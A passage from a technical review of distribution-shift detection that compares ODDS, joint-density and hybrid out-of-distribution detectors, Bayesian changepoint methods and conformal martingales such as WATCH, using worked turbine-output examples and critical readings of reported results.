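A later experiment suggests that prediction error is a poor substitute for measuring detection. Oda (2026), in *Evidence Before Expansion*, compared seven policies for deciding when to add a model, though not ODDS or MOLe. When all the policies assigned incoming data to models in the same way, the adaptive ones reached similar accuracies on an artificial stream, between 93.9% and 94.5%. But during a gradual drift, the rate at which they added models ranged from 0.10 for Oda's method to 1.0 for a policy that always adds one.

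The regression tasks cannot show that combining the two signals helps. The inputs have the same distribution in every task, so only the labels can reveal a new task. A likelihood ratio with constant prior odds might have done as well as the combined score.

The HalfCheetah tasks are more relevant, because a robot on a slope or with a weak joint passes through different states. However, Xu and colleagues do not report how much the inputs shifted. With clipped joints, the type of shift depends on which action the data record. If they record the action the controller requested, the same state and action now lead to a different next state, which is a concept shift. If they record the action after clipping, the physics is unchanged and only P(X) differs. None of the three domains is clearly a pure covariate shift.

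The closest thing to a detection result is a set of plots in which z jumps when the task changes to a very different one. The plots are evidence that the system responds to some changes, but the response is in z, which is not part of ODDS.

Suitable measures already existed. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) had scored detectors of changed dynamics in simulated control tasks by AUC, delay and false-alarm rate a few months before Xu and colleagues presented their work at a NeurIPS workshop. They report none of these. Nor did they run Mahalanobis distance or an error threshold for comparison. (Softmax confidence would not have worked, since all their labels are numbers.)

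### Later work

The only later use of Mixture of Basis on record seems to be by one of its creators. In *Real World Time Series Benchmark Datasets with Distribution Shifts*, Pasula (2023) ran it on the prices of three kinds of crude oil, along with MOLe and the two single-model baselines, to test whether forecasts improved when the models received a label for the current market regime. They improved for every method, oil and forecasting horizon. But Pasula computed the labels partly from later prices, so they may have leaked information about the future, and the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that Mixture of Basis had failed to infer the regimes by itself. The paper reports no detection results.

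Two later papers on detecting changed tasks do not include ODDS in their comparisons. In *Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Dick, Nath and colleagues (2024) tested a new detector on HalfCheetah with a faulty joint, wind and a changed target velocity. They compared it with two other methods, mainly by the reward the robot earned. *DEEDEE* (2025) reports AUROCs for individual transitions in three simulated control tasks.

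### The missing experiment

A proper test would cover all four cases of shift and give every detector the same false-alarm rate. Xu and colleagues' regression tasks need only one change, which is to let the inputs move as well. Suppose the training inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the shifted ones between 0 and 2, so that half of them remain in the familiar range:

| Case | Inputs | Labels | Result to look for at a 5% false-alarm rate |
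|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | −1 to 1 | Old task | Every detector flags about 5% |
| Covariate shift | 0 to 2 | Old task | Mahalanobis distance flags many samples; ODDS flags mainly those that the old models predict badly |
| Concept shift | −1 to 1 | New task | Input-only scores stay at 5%; ODDS flags at least as many as an error threshold |
| Combined shift | 0 to 2 | New task | ODDS flags more than any detector that uses only one signal |

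ODDS is most likely to perform poorly in the third row, because close agreement between the networks can lower the score. This row also helps check the experiment, since an input-only score that rose above 5% would mean that the inputs had changed by accident. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a model for tabular data. Artificial concept shifts severely reduced the model's accuracy but left the detector's AUROC unchanged.

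Detectors need to be compared at equal false-alarm rates because results at their default thresholds can be very misleading. Suppose a detector catches 60% of novel samples while flagging 20% of familiar ones. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, raising the threshold until it flags only 1% of familiar samples lowers its detection rate to 11%. A second detector that catches 40% of novel samples at a 1% false-alarm rate is much better, although 40% is lower than the first detector's original 60%.

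*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) comes closest to this experiment. It compares detectors on streams with a concept shift, a covariate shift or no change, after adjusting their thresholds on unchanged streams. The error-based detectors also raised alarms under covariate shift, while an input-only detector missed every concept shift. Matching the false-alarm rates was difficult. Two detectors raised false alarms at every setting, and a third, calibrated to raise none, still raised them on two of five new unchanged streams. The false-alarm rate therefore needs checking on data not used to set the threshold. None of the artificial streams combined the two shifts, and the study did not test ODDS.

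Researchers can also build all four cases from real data. In *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026), pairs of datasets on electricity prices and forest types differ in their inputs, their labelling rule, both or neither. Biased sampling changes the inputs, and swapping labels within one region changes the rule. Oda used the pairs to compare whole datasets, but the same method of building them would work for single samples.

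The two kinds of shift are harder to separate in a robot, because new physics also changes which states the robot reaches. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) therefore simulate changed dynamics live instead of editing old recordings. They ran eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander, including Mahalanobis distance, ensemble disagreement and the error of a dynamics model, and compared scores from disturbed and undisturbed runs at the same time steps. To isolate a concept shift, one could put the simulator into states from old recordings, apply the recorded actions and let the new physics run for one step each time. A different controller under the old physics would produce a covariate shift, and an ordinary run under the new physics would produce a combined shift.

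The comparison should include two baselines, ODDS with constant prior odds and the networks' disagreement alone. If the full score did no better than these in the last row, there would be little reason to combine the signals. The alternative model should train only on earlier labels, so that ODDS has no unfair advantage.

The next test could run each detector inside Mixture of Basis, with the same buffer and starting models. It should measure prediction error and count both the models added for familiar tasks and the new tasks that got no new model. Both counts are necessary. The most cautious version of Oda's method never wrongly added or reused a model on the artificial stream, but it did so by keeping a single model and putting off its decisions. Its accuracy was 85%, compared with 91% for a less cautious version.

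## Can a model of inputs and labels together do the same job?

A joint density model estimates p(x,y) = p(x)p(y|x) from the training data, and a detector can flag every pair to which the model gives a low density. In principle this detects both kinds of shift, because an unfamiliar input has a low p(x) and a label that doesn't follow the training relation has a low p(y|x). In practice it can only partly replace ODDS. A very high p(x) can offset a low p(y|x), so the detector can miss an unlikely label on a very typical input, and p(x) is hard to learn for images. Two neural methods built on this idea score the model's own prediction instead of the observed label, so they cannot detect a pure concept shift.

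### Density and odds

Let p be the distribution of familiar pairs and q that of novel ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a pair is novel are

[P(O)/P(I)] × [q(x)/p(x)] × [q(y|x)/p(y|x)]

The first bracket is how common novel pairs are relative to familiar ones. The first two brackets together are the prior odds in ODDS, which Xu and colleagues estimate from the disagreement between networks. The third is the likelihood ratio, for which they fit an alternative model to recent data. Flagging pairs with a low p(x,y) amounts to the same calculation with q(x,y) held constant, which assumes that novel pairs are spread evenly over every possible combination of input and label.

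This assumption is crude, but it removes the need for an alternative model. A density detector would catch the faulty meter reading of 1,000 kW that ODDS missed, because that reading has a very low joint density.

Replacing disagreement with p(x) also changes the result for the cold day. If all five turbine networks ignore temperature, their forecasts agree at −15 °C and ODDS is unlikely to flag the day. If temperatures average 10 °C with a standard deviation of 7 °C, p(x) is nearly 600 times lower at −15 °C than at the average, regardless of the forecasts. An accurate forecast can cancel an alarm in ODDS, but the joint density stays low however well the label fits, as it did for the correctly tagged eclipse.

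### A typical input can hide an unlikely label

If there are seven weather features, as in CLeaR, and each follows an independent bell curve, then −2 log p(x,y) is, apart from a constant, the sum of eight squared deviations, seven for the weather and one for the label, with each deviation measured in standard deviations. A threshold of 15.5 on this sum flags 5% of familiar pairs.

| Reading | Weather | Label | Total |
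|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature at its average, output 50 kW below the forecast | 0 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Healthy turbine, average over all weather | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Unusual weather, output exactly as forecast | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The aged turbine's reading in the first row looks more familiar than the average healthy reading. In such weather, the output would have to differ from the forecast by 79 kW to set off an alarm. With a detector that used p(y|x) alone and had the same false-alarm rate, a difference of 39 kW would be enough.

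The problem grows with the number of input features, because random variation in p(x) drowns out the label. The next table gives the share of the aged turbine's readings that the joint density catches at a false-alarm rate of 5%, if the weather has not changed:

| Input features | Readings caught |
|---|---|
| None (label only) | 71% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 7 | 37% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 3,072, as many as the pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image | 6% |

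When the input has thousands of features and the label is a single number, the joint density is in effect a detector of unusual inputs. All this assumes that the model gives both densities exactly.

### Why unfamiliar images can get higher likelihoods

Generative models learn the distribution of their training images, but the p(x) they estimate can be higher for out-of-distribution images than for in-distribution ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers from SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images.

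One reason is that samples from a high-dimensional distribution rarely fall near its densest point. Suppose that each of the 3,072 pixel values in familiar images independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while greyer, novel images have pixel values with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. A density model of the familiar images gives a pixel value z a log-likelihood of −z²/2 plus a constant. The average of −z²/2 is −0.5 for familiar images and −0.125 for grey ones, so over the whole image the grey ones have a log-likelihood about 1,150 higher. Among familiar images the log-likelihood has a standard deviation of only 39, so practically every grey image gets a higher likelihood than every familiar one, and the AUROC is close to 0%. This happens even though the density model is perfect, because the grey images lie where the density is highest, and that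 region is so small that familiar images almost never fall in it.

A detector could also flag unusually high likelihoods, which would work in this example but not when novel images get the same likelihoods as familiar ones.

The other reason is that the models, Nalisnick and colleagues suspect, capture low-level statistics, such as how neighbouring pixels relate, more than the objects in the picture. Their mathematical analysis covers a version of Glow, an invertible image model, simplified so that it stretches space by the same factor everywhere. For this version, the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result would persist whatever the parameter values, so longer training would not remove it.

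Aldomà and colleagues cite later work that found higher likelihoods for simpler images and proposed correcting for complexity. The published results for that correction need caution because, according to *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* (2020), they come from comparing novel images with familiar images from the training set, instead of familiar images the model hadn't been trained on. The AUROC can differ substantially between these two comparisons.

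### Deep hybrid models

If the problem comes from modelling pixels, a model can estimate the density of learned features instead. In *Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao and Zhang (2022) feed the features from one network to both a final layer, which classifies them to give p(y|x), and a normalising flow, which estimates their density. A normalising flow is an invertible network that transforms its input to follow standard bell curves and calculates how much the transformation stretches or compresses space.

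They train both parts together because labels define what counts as novel. In their example, the same two test pictures are familiar if the training pictures are labeled 1, 2 and 3, and novel if the labels are "red" and "blue". A model of p(x) alone cannot distinguish these cases because it doesn't use the labels.

They factorise the joint distribution of the label y, the input x and the network's parameters θ, given the training data D:

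p(y, x, θ | D) = p(y | x, θ) × p(x | D) × p(θ | D)

The three factors represent how noisy the label is, how unfamiliar the input is and how uncertain the parameters are. A single trained network fixes θ, so only the first two factors remain. The factorisation assumes that x and θ are independent because a new input may come from a source unrelated to the training data.

The flow measures the density of the features, p(h), but the method needs p(x). The two are close only if the network roughly preserves volumes. To encourage this, Cao and Zhang apply spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. These are their AUROCs, averaged over ten runs:

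| Detector | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 92.3% | 86.8% | 80.6% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 98.0% | 92.1% | 85.4% |
| Hybrid without spectral normalisation | 99.8% | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Full hybrid | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The full hybrid also reached 100% on virtual assistant requests that matched no known intent. Without spectral normalisation, results ranged from below 90% to 100% depending on the random seed.

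Perfect scores on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 are hard to believe. They mean that every novel image scored as more novel than every familiar one, even though CIFAR-100 contains pickup trucks and CIFAR-10 contains trucks. Kim and Yoon's best detector averaged an AUROC of 83.8% with CIFAR-100 as the training data.

The theory does not explain such a result either. Cao and Zhang calculate that a network of ten blocks would change volumes by a factor of about 1.14 for data that vary in three dimensions, but the same formula gives a factor of 93 for a hundred dimensions. Their theorem also requires a stretching limit below 1 for the learned part of each block, but they set the limit to 6 for images because the usual estimate of the stretching is far too high for convolutional layers. Spectral normalisation may well help, but it is still unproven that p(h) approximates p(x) for the networks they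 tested.

The method scores a new image by p(x) times the highest softmax probability, or by p(x) alone. The score doesn't use the observed label, so its AUROC under a pure concept shift is 50%.

### A joint likelihood for scientific predictions

Raonic, Mishra and Lanthaler (2026), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, apply the idea to regression, where the label can be a whole map of temperatures or flow velocities. They train a diffusion model on pairs (x,y), separately from the model that makes the predictions. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic data step by step, and the amount by which these steps expand or compress space yields a density. For a new input, the method works as follows:

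1. The regression model predicts y_pred from x.
2. The diffusion model computes log p(x, y_pred).
3. The detector flags the input if this value is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median for a few dozen training samples.

To find predictions with large errors, Raonic and colleagues derive a rough bound in which the error is at most a constant divided by p(x, y_pred), the joint density of the input and the prediction. A high likelihood should then guarantee a small error, but a low one doesn't necessarily mean a large error. However, the derivation assumes that the density never exceeds 1, and most of the log-likelihoods they report are positive, which means the density is above 1. The support for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

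They tested it on simulated waves, fluid flow, humidity forecasts and brain scans. Scatter plots show errors falling as the likelihood rises. In the table, the AUROC is the chance that a badly predicted sample gets a lower likelihood than a well predicted one:

| Task | Change between training and test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Wave equation | Wider range of initial waves | 93.6% |
| Fluid flow, trained on one kind of initial state | Five other kinds | 99.9% |
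| Fluid flow, trained on a mix of three kinds | Three other kinds as well | 99.2% |
| Humidity 12 hours ahead, trained on South America | Australia and Oceania, Africa, Asia | 99.2% |
| Outlining brain tumours | Other tumours, scan types and viewing angles | 80.8% |

On the wave equation, the detector accepted predictions with large errors in 4.0% of all samples and rejected good predictions in 10.5%, which is consistent with a bound that holds in only one direction.

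Raonic and colleagues also tested disagreement on the same task. They retrained the regression model with dropout, which switches off random units, and measured how much its predictions varied when different units were off. The AUROC was at best 64%, or 82% for a version that adapts the dropout rates, compared with 95.5% for the joint likelihood. This favours densities, although dropout is an approximation that takes little compute, and a deep ensemble might have done better.

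A small example shows why the score should include the prediction. A function oscillates slowly for negative x and very fast for positive x, and the training inputs cover both sides equally, so p(x) does not distinguish them. The regression model learns the slow side well, but on the fast side it predicts values close to the average. The joint density there is spread thinly over all possible values of y, so the likelihood is low where the predictions are bad.

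Raonic and colleagues also argue that p(x) alone fails. On the mixed fluid-flow task, a detector based on it classified only 40% of samples correctly, compared with 95% for the joint likelihood. This was partly because it gave the highest likelihoods to a kind of flow on which the regression model made large errors. But that kind of flow was in the training data and the regression model had failed to learn it, so a detector of novel inputs should not flag it. The experiment is good evidence that familiar inputs can be hard to predict, but it does little to show that p(x) is a poor measure of familiarity.

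### Scoring the prediction or the label

The regression model computes y_pred from x, so p(x, y_pred) is another score that depends only on the input. If the turbine has aged, a diffusion model trained on data from the healthy turbine still gives the 800 kW forecast a normal score.

Once the label arrives, a user could replace the prediction with it. The diffusion model would then score the observed pair and could respond to a concept shift, but it would have the problem with typical inputs.

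The joint model also has trouble with image likelihoods. For CIFAR-10, Raonic and colleagues added the predicted class to each image as an extra layer of identical pixels. SVHN images got higher joint likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, as they had under p(x). The researchers then filled the layer with random classes drawn from the classifier's probabilities, so that an uncertain prediction produced a noisy layer. SVHN images no longer scored higher, but the two sets' scores still overlapped. Keeping only the CIFAR-10 images that the classifier got right with high confidence separated the sets better. A deployed detector could select images by confidence, but without labels it could not check whether the classifications were right.

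### The case for the joint distribution

Aldomà and colleagues argue that uncertainty about labels is not enough. They propose adding a third kind, domain uncertainty, to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and using p(x) to measure it on a continuous scale. Multiplying p(x) by p(y|x) gives the joint distribution, which they regard as the only complete representation.

Their experimental support is a risk-coverage comparison, in which they discarded the most suspicious images and measured accuracy on the rest. Ranking the images by the "true" p(x)p(y|x) did substantially better than ranking them by softmax confidence or by either part of the ensemble's uncertainty. They present this as an upper bound, since the true density is not available in practice.

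The upper bound is weak evidence of what a real detector could achieve. Nobody knows the true density of natural photographs, and the paper does not explain how it obtained the density it used. Any score that reliably ranked the house numbers last would have produced a large gain. The house numbers made up a fifth of the test images, and the networks necessarily got all of them wrong, so discarding exactly those images would raise accuracy from about 54% to 68%.

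Aldomà and colleagues concede two of the main objections. They accept that learning p(x) for complex data is infeasible under standard training, and that more computing power would not solve this. They also accept that the joint distribution mixes its sources of uncertainty, so a low value does not show whether the input is strange, the label is noisy or the model lacks data. To save computation, they suggest using p(x) as a filter before the model makes a prediction. This keeps p(x) and p(y|x) separate, and most of their argument supports that at least as well as it supports multiplying them.

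### Separate scores for style and class

Tian and colleagues split a classifier's output into two such signals without estimating a density. A logit is the product of the length of the feature vector f, the length of the class's weight vector w_k and the cosine of the angle φ_k between them. The largest logit minus the average logit is therefore

‖f‖ × (largest ‖w_k‖ cos φ_k − average ‖w_k‖ cos φ_k)

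The first factor, g, is the length of the feature vector f, which they expect to shrink when the style of an image changes, for example through blur. The second, h, is the gap between the angular term of the predicted class and that of the runner-up, which they expect to shrink when the object belongs to no known class. Low values indicate a novel input. If f has length 5 and the three classes have angular terms of 0.8, 0.2 and −0.4, then h = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the product of g and h is 3. Halving the length lowers the product to 1.5 and leaves h unchanged.

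They call h a concept shift score and write it as h(y,x), but y is the predicted class, so the score can respond only to semantic shift and other changes in the images. These are the AUROCs for a network they trained to make both factors more sensitive:

| Training data → novel data | g (style) | h (class) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → corrupted CIFAR-10 | 76.8% | 73.8% | 78.0% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 89.1% | 91.3% | 92.3% |
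| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 99.4% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 93.2% | 88.7% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 60.7% | 79.7% | 71.4% |

The first two rows follow the intended pattern, with g better for corrupted images and h better for new classes, but the differences are small. The project page, *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Calibration*, explains that the two shifts almost always occur together in images, so both scores can rise and fall at the same time. In the last row, g is little better than guessing, and multiplying h by g lowers h's result by more than eight points.

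### Multiply, require agreement or alarm on any signal

Signals can also be combined by requiring them to agree, rather than by multiplying them. *Uncertainty-Aware Continual Learning for Open-World Intent Discovery Under an evolving Label Space* (Pisante and Formentin, 2026) takes this approach to sort requests to a dialogue system by what the user wants and to find kinds of request that are not yet known. It treats a request as possibly novel only if the classifier's confidence is low, the uncertainty about the request's internal representation is high, and the request's density among known requests is low. It then groups these candidates and adds a new class only for a large, dense group with low average uncertainty.

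Pisante and Formentin tested the method with 50 known and 50 new kinds of request. Over five runs, 74–88% of the requests it flagged were new, but it found only 39–61% of the new ones. This caution makes sense when a false alarm can add a spurious class that the system then keeps. They did not try a looser rule on the same signals, so it is unclear how many new requests the method missed because it required the signals to agree.

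Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Are All Outliers Alike?*, show the opposite danger, that any one signal misses whole kinds of novelty. They placed three clusters of outliers around two crescent-shaped classes: one far from all the data, one far from each class and one between the classes. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar points, four detectors individually caught between 15% and 81% of the outliers, while a weighted sum of all four caught 99.6%. The sum usually helped on real images too. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, it caught 86% of SVHN images, compared with 73% for Mahalanobis distance. With SVHN as the training data, it did slightly worse than Mahalanobis distance.

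The choice between the rules depends on which shifts are likely. Suppose one signal measures how unusual the input is and another how unusual the label is, and both follow independent standard bell curves on familiar data. Adding them corresponds to multiplying odds or densities, whose logarithms add. The table sets every rule to an overall false-alarm rate of 5% and shows the share of novel samples it catches:

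| What changes | Add the signals | Both must agree | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal rises by 2.5 | 55% | 21% | 71% |
| Both rise by 2.5 | 97% | 92% | 91% |
| Label signal rises by 2.5, input signal falls by 1.5 | 17% | 1% | 71% |

Adding the two signals works best when both rise, as when a shift brings both unusual inputs and surprising labels. In the last row, the new inputs are more typical than the old ones, so the first two rules miss the change in the labels. Raising an alarm on either signal is never much worse than the best rule in this example, and it also records which signal caused the alarm. CLeaR works this way, with one threshold for the weather and another for the power.

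Requiring agreement performs poorly in the table because the signals there follow bell curves, which rarely produce extreme false values. If a sensor sometimes fails and pushes one signal to 50, the other two rules raise an alarm every time, but the agreement rule does so only if the second signal is also high. That protection disappears if one fault disturbs both signals. For example, a broken thermometer could make the weather look strange and also spoil the power forecast.

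## How can a stream of samples show which shift has occurred?

One noisy sample is usually too little evidence of a shift, but many samples together can be enough. A monitor that tracks the inputs and the prediction errors separately can often distinguish a covariate shift from a concept shift. A combined shift is harder to identify because it can trigger alarms for both the inputs and the errors, and so can an extreme covariate shift.

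### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose wear lowers a turbine's output by 20 kW, which is one standard deviation of the noise. After the change, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the worn and healthy forecasts averages 0.5 per reading, with a standard deviation of 1. Raising prior odds of 0.005 to even odds requires a ratio of 200, whose logarithm is 5.3. Fewer than one in a million of the worn turbine's readings reach 5.3 on their own, but the logarithms add across independent readings. After 11 readings, the average total is just above 5.3, and the total passes 5.3 in about half of all cases. After 25 readings, it does so in about 92%.

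This calculation assumes that all the readings share one shift. A reading from a healthy turbine lowers the total by 0.5 on average, so if only one reading in ten is abnormal, the total falls by an average of 4 over ten readings. Adding up evidence is therefore suited to lasting changes such as wear, and a threshold on single readings to isolated faults.

It also assumes that the errors are independent. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and no other link to earlier errors, a long series contains only about a third as much information about the mean as the same number of independent errors. A monitor that doesn't account for this correlation counts the same evidence more than once. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) raises this issue for monitors of forecasting models, whose scores can be dependent because the forecast errors are.

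A total that starts on the first day of operation responds slowly. After 1,000 healthy readings it is about −500, and the worn turbine needs another 1,000 readings to bring it back to zero. CUSUM (cumulative sum), a classic remedy, resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. Dick and colleagues describe MBCD, which uses a version of CUSUM for agents that learn by trial and error. An ensemble estimates the probability of each observed transition, and the test determines whether the current task continues, an earlier one has returned or a new one has begun. MBCD is similar to ODDS, but it also remembers earlier tasks.

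### Changepoints and surprise

Adams and MacKay give every possible start date a probability instead of choosing one. They call the time since the last change the run length. At each step the current run ends with a probability called the hazard, which they set to 1/250 in two of their three examples. Each possible run has its own forecast, based only on the data since that run began, and the run becomes more probable if its forecast of the next value is better than the other runs' forecasts. If a turbine suddenly lost power eleven readings ago, the run that began then soon becomes more probable than the old one, so the method also estimates when the change happened.

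Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, show how closely this kind of updating resembles ODDS. They assume that the parameters behind the data change with a fixed probability p_c at every step. Exact Bayesian updating then blends two beliefs, one that adds the new value to the old data and one that starts afresh from the new value alone. The weight on the fresh start is

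γ = mS / (1 + mS), with m = p_c / (1 − p_c)

The Bayes factor surprise, S, is the probability of the new value under the belief held before any data, divided by its probability under the current belief. Multiplying S by m, the prior odds of a change, gives the odds that a change has just occurred. ODDS also multiplies a likelihood ratio by prior odds.

Suppose the current forecast is 800 kW with a standard deviation of 20 kW. Before any data, the belief was that a turbine's average output in such weather lies around 800 kW, with a standard deviation of 100 kW. With p_c = 0.005, single readings give:

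| Reading | Surprise S | Odds of a change, mS | Weight on a fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 kW | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 750 kW | 4.0 | 0.020 | 2% |
| 700 kW | 33,000 | 164 | 99.4% |

The denominator of S corresponds to the basis model's likelihood in ODDS, but the numerators differ. Liakoni and colleagues use a broad belief that contains no recent data, whereas Xu and colleagues adapt their alternative model to recent observations. The reading of 750 kW had a likelihood ratio of 23 when the alternative described the aged turbine exactly, compared with 4 when the alternative is the broad belief. But the broad belief cannot have been fitted to the label being tested. The two ratios would be closer if ODDS used its alternative model before adapting it to recent data, although that model's starting weights are not a probability distribution over tasks.

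The prior odds also differ, because m is the same for every input and does not shrink when networks agree. The response is gradual, whereas ODDS either adds a sample to its buffer or leaves it out.

Liakoni and colleagues measured how accurately their algorithms tracked a changing mean, but not how often the algorithms detected changes correctly. A version that followed 20 possible histories was almost as accurate as the exact calculation and used much less memory.

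Neither method separates the two kinds of shift by itself, because neither distinguishes inputs from labels. One could run one detector on the inputs and another on the labels, using label forecasts that depend on the input. Adams and MacKay assume that values within a run are independent and come from one distribution. An input detector built on that assumption would have trouble with weather and might report a change with every storm.

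### A bet against "no change"

Bayesian detectors need a model of what the data might look like after a change. A conformal martingale needs only familiar data for comparison. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, build their monitor on this method, which in its basic form works as follows:

1. Score each labelled sample by its prediction error.
2. Turn the score into a conformal p-value by ranking it among the scores of familiar samples. If nothing has changed, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
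3. Let an imaginary gambler with one unit of money bet that the next p-value will be low. The bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 − p.
4. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches a threshold c.

P-values of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.05 multiply the wealth by 1.48, 1.40 and 1.45, which triples it. If nothing has changed, the multiplier averages exactly 1 whatever happened before, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. This makes the wealth a martingale, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches c is at most 1/c. An alarm threshold of c = 100 therefore keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

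For the aged turbine that loses 50 kW, the p-values average about 0.07, and the wealth passes 100 after about 13 readings. A likelihood ratio that used the exact new distribution would, on average, gather that much evidence in two readings. The wealth grows more slowly because each bet can multiply it by at most 1.5, so an alarm takes at least 12 readings, however extreme they are. This limit also prevents a single freak reading from setting off an alarm.

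WATCH divides its money among bets on low p-values, bets on high ones and no bet, and adjusts the split according to how well each option has done. One fifth of the starting money always stays evenly spread, so the gains and losses on that part cancel. The total therefore never falls below one fifth of its starting value, which helps the monitor respond after a long quiet period.

### Separating the shifts with two martingales

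The basic martingale responds to harmless covariate shifts as well as concept shifts. WATCH therefore adjusts the p-values for the change in the inputs, giving each calibration score a weight equal to the new density of its input divided by the old density.

Suppose 80 of 100 calibration readings come from steady wind and 20 from gusty wind. Errors exceed 30 kW in 4 of the steady readings and 10 of the gusty ones, so an error of 30 kW has a p-value of about 0.14. If 80% of the new readings come from gusty wind, each gusty calibration reading gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each steady one 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The weighted p-value is then

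(4 × 0.25 + 10 × 4) / (80 × 0.25 + 20 × 4) = 0.41

The error is quite normal for such weather, so it is no evidence of wear.

To decide when to start weighting, WATCH runs a second martingale on the inputs alone, using the distance to the nearest familiar input as the score. Once this one has grown enough, WATCH trains a classifier to tell recent inputs from old ones and calculates the weights from its output. The two martingales together give a diagnosis:

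| Input-only martingale | Weighted martingale | WATCH's diagnosis | Other possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No shift | A shift too small or too recent to detect |
| High | Low | Benign covariate shift | A combined shift whose change in the rule is still too small to detect |
| High | High | Extreme covariate shift | Combined shift |
| Low | High | Concept shift | A combined shift whose change in the inputs the distance score misses |

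The case in the third row is the main weakness for detecting combined shifts. If a cold spell and wear arrive together, both martingales grow and WATCH attributes the alarm to the cold. A further test on labels from weather that occurred both before and after the change could reveal the wear, if there are enough of them.

*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) also uses one martingale for each kind of shift, but it scores concept shift by the distance to the nearest sample with the same label, which tests whether P(X|Y) has changed. If photographs of cats become darker, P(X|Y) changes even though the rule for recognising a cat stays the same, so the two martingales separate the shifts less well.

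### Delays and unnecessary alarms

Prinster and colleagues simulated concept shifts in three tabular datasets by altering the labels for some inputs. They compared WATCH with an earlier method by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which tracks how often the label falls outside the model's prediction interval. All methods had a false-alarm limit of 1%. The table shows the average number of samples between the change and the alarm, over 200 runs:

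| Data | WATCH | Unweighted martingale | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

Both martingales are at least three times as fast as the earlier method, but weighting does not make them faster. Under a looser rule that allows an average of one false alarm per 20,000 samples, the advantage over Podkopaev and Ramdas's corresponding method shrinks to nine samples on medical spending (102 against 111) and disappears on bike rentals.

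Weighting reduces unnecessary alarms. When the patients in the medical data became younger and better educated, the model's prediction intervals still contained the true spending at least 90% of the time. The unweighted martingale raised an alarm anyway, while the weighted one adapted. On mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, WATCH averaged 12.2 unnecessary alarms, compared with 34.3 for the unweighted martingale, but it also missed slightly more shifts (6.6 compared with 5.9). WATCH's calibration data in the image experiments included some corrupted images, which may have given it an advantage.

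On the medical data, the two martingales also moved as expected under a benign covariate shift, an extreme covariate shift and a concept shift. None of these three tests combined covariate and concept shift. The plots show averages over 200 runs, so we can't tell from them how often a single run would be enough to identify the shift correctly.

An independent comparison supports the claim about speed. In *What Changed?*, Oda re-implemented WATCH and ran it on STAGGER, an artificial stream with abrupt changes. WATCH detected the changes within 34–51 samples, much faster than monitors that compare blocks of data, and identified covariate shifts within 55–103 samples.

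### When the weights or the reference data are wrong

The weighted martingale tests two assumptions at once, that P(Y|X) is unchanged and that the estimated weights are right, so an alarm can mean that either is false. Prinster and colleagues show this with artificial data in which no straight boundary separates the old inputs from the new. Logistic regression could not learn the weights, so WATCH raised an alarm although only the inputs had changed. A small neural network learned the weights well enough to avoid the alarm. Even a suitable classifier needs inputs from after the shift to learn the weights, so they are least reliable just after a shift.

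Weighting fails if the new inputs fall outside the training support. Suppose no calibration reading resembles a day at −15 °C, and the new reading receives 95% of the total weight. The p-value then depends almost entirely on the random number that breaks ties, rather than on the label. In such cases WATCH drops the random number. Here that limits the p-value to 0.05, so the gambler wins whatever the turbine produces. The alarm is a sensible warning that the system has no comparable data, but it is not evidence of a concept shift.

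If new samples keep joining the reference set, a shift gradually contaminates it. After 500 shifted readings have joined 1,000 old ones, a third of the set comes from the new distribution, and further shifted readings look less unusual. WATCH freezes the set once it starts weighting. But if the frozen set happens to contain unusually small errors, all later p-values tend to be too low, and the gambler can profit even though nothing has changed.

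The 1% limit therefore strictly holds only if each new sample gets fresh calibration data or the frozen set represents the old distribution perfectly. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) leaves the same gap and checks its false-alarm rate by experiment. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) uses a different martingale to restore the guarantee, and *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) adds a penalty for the uncertainty in the reference set.

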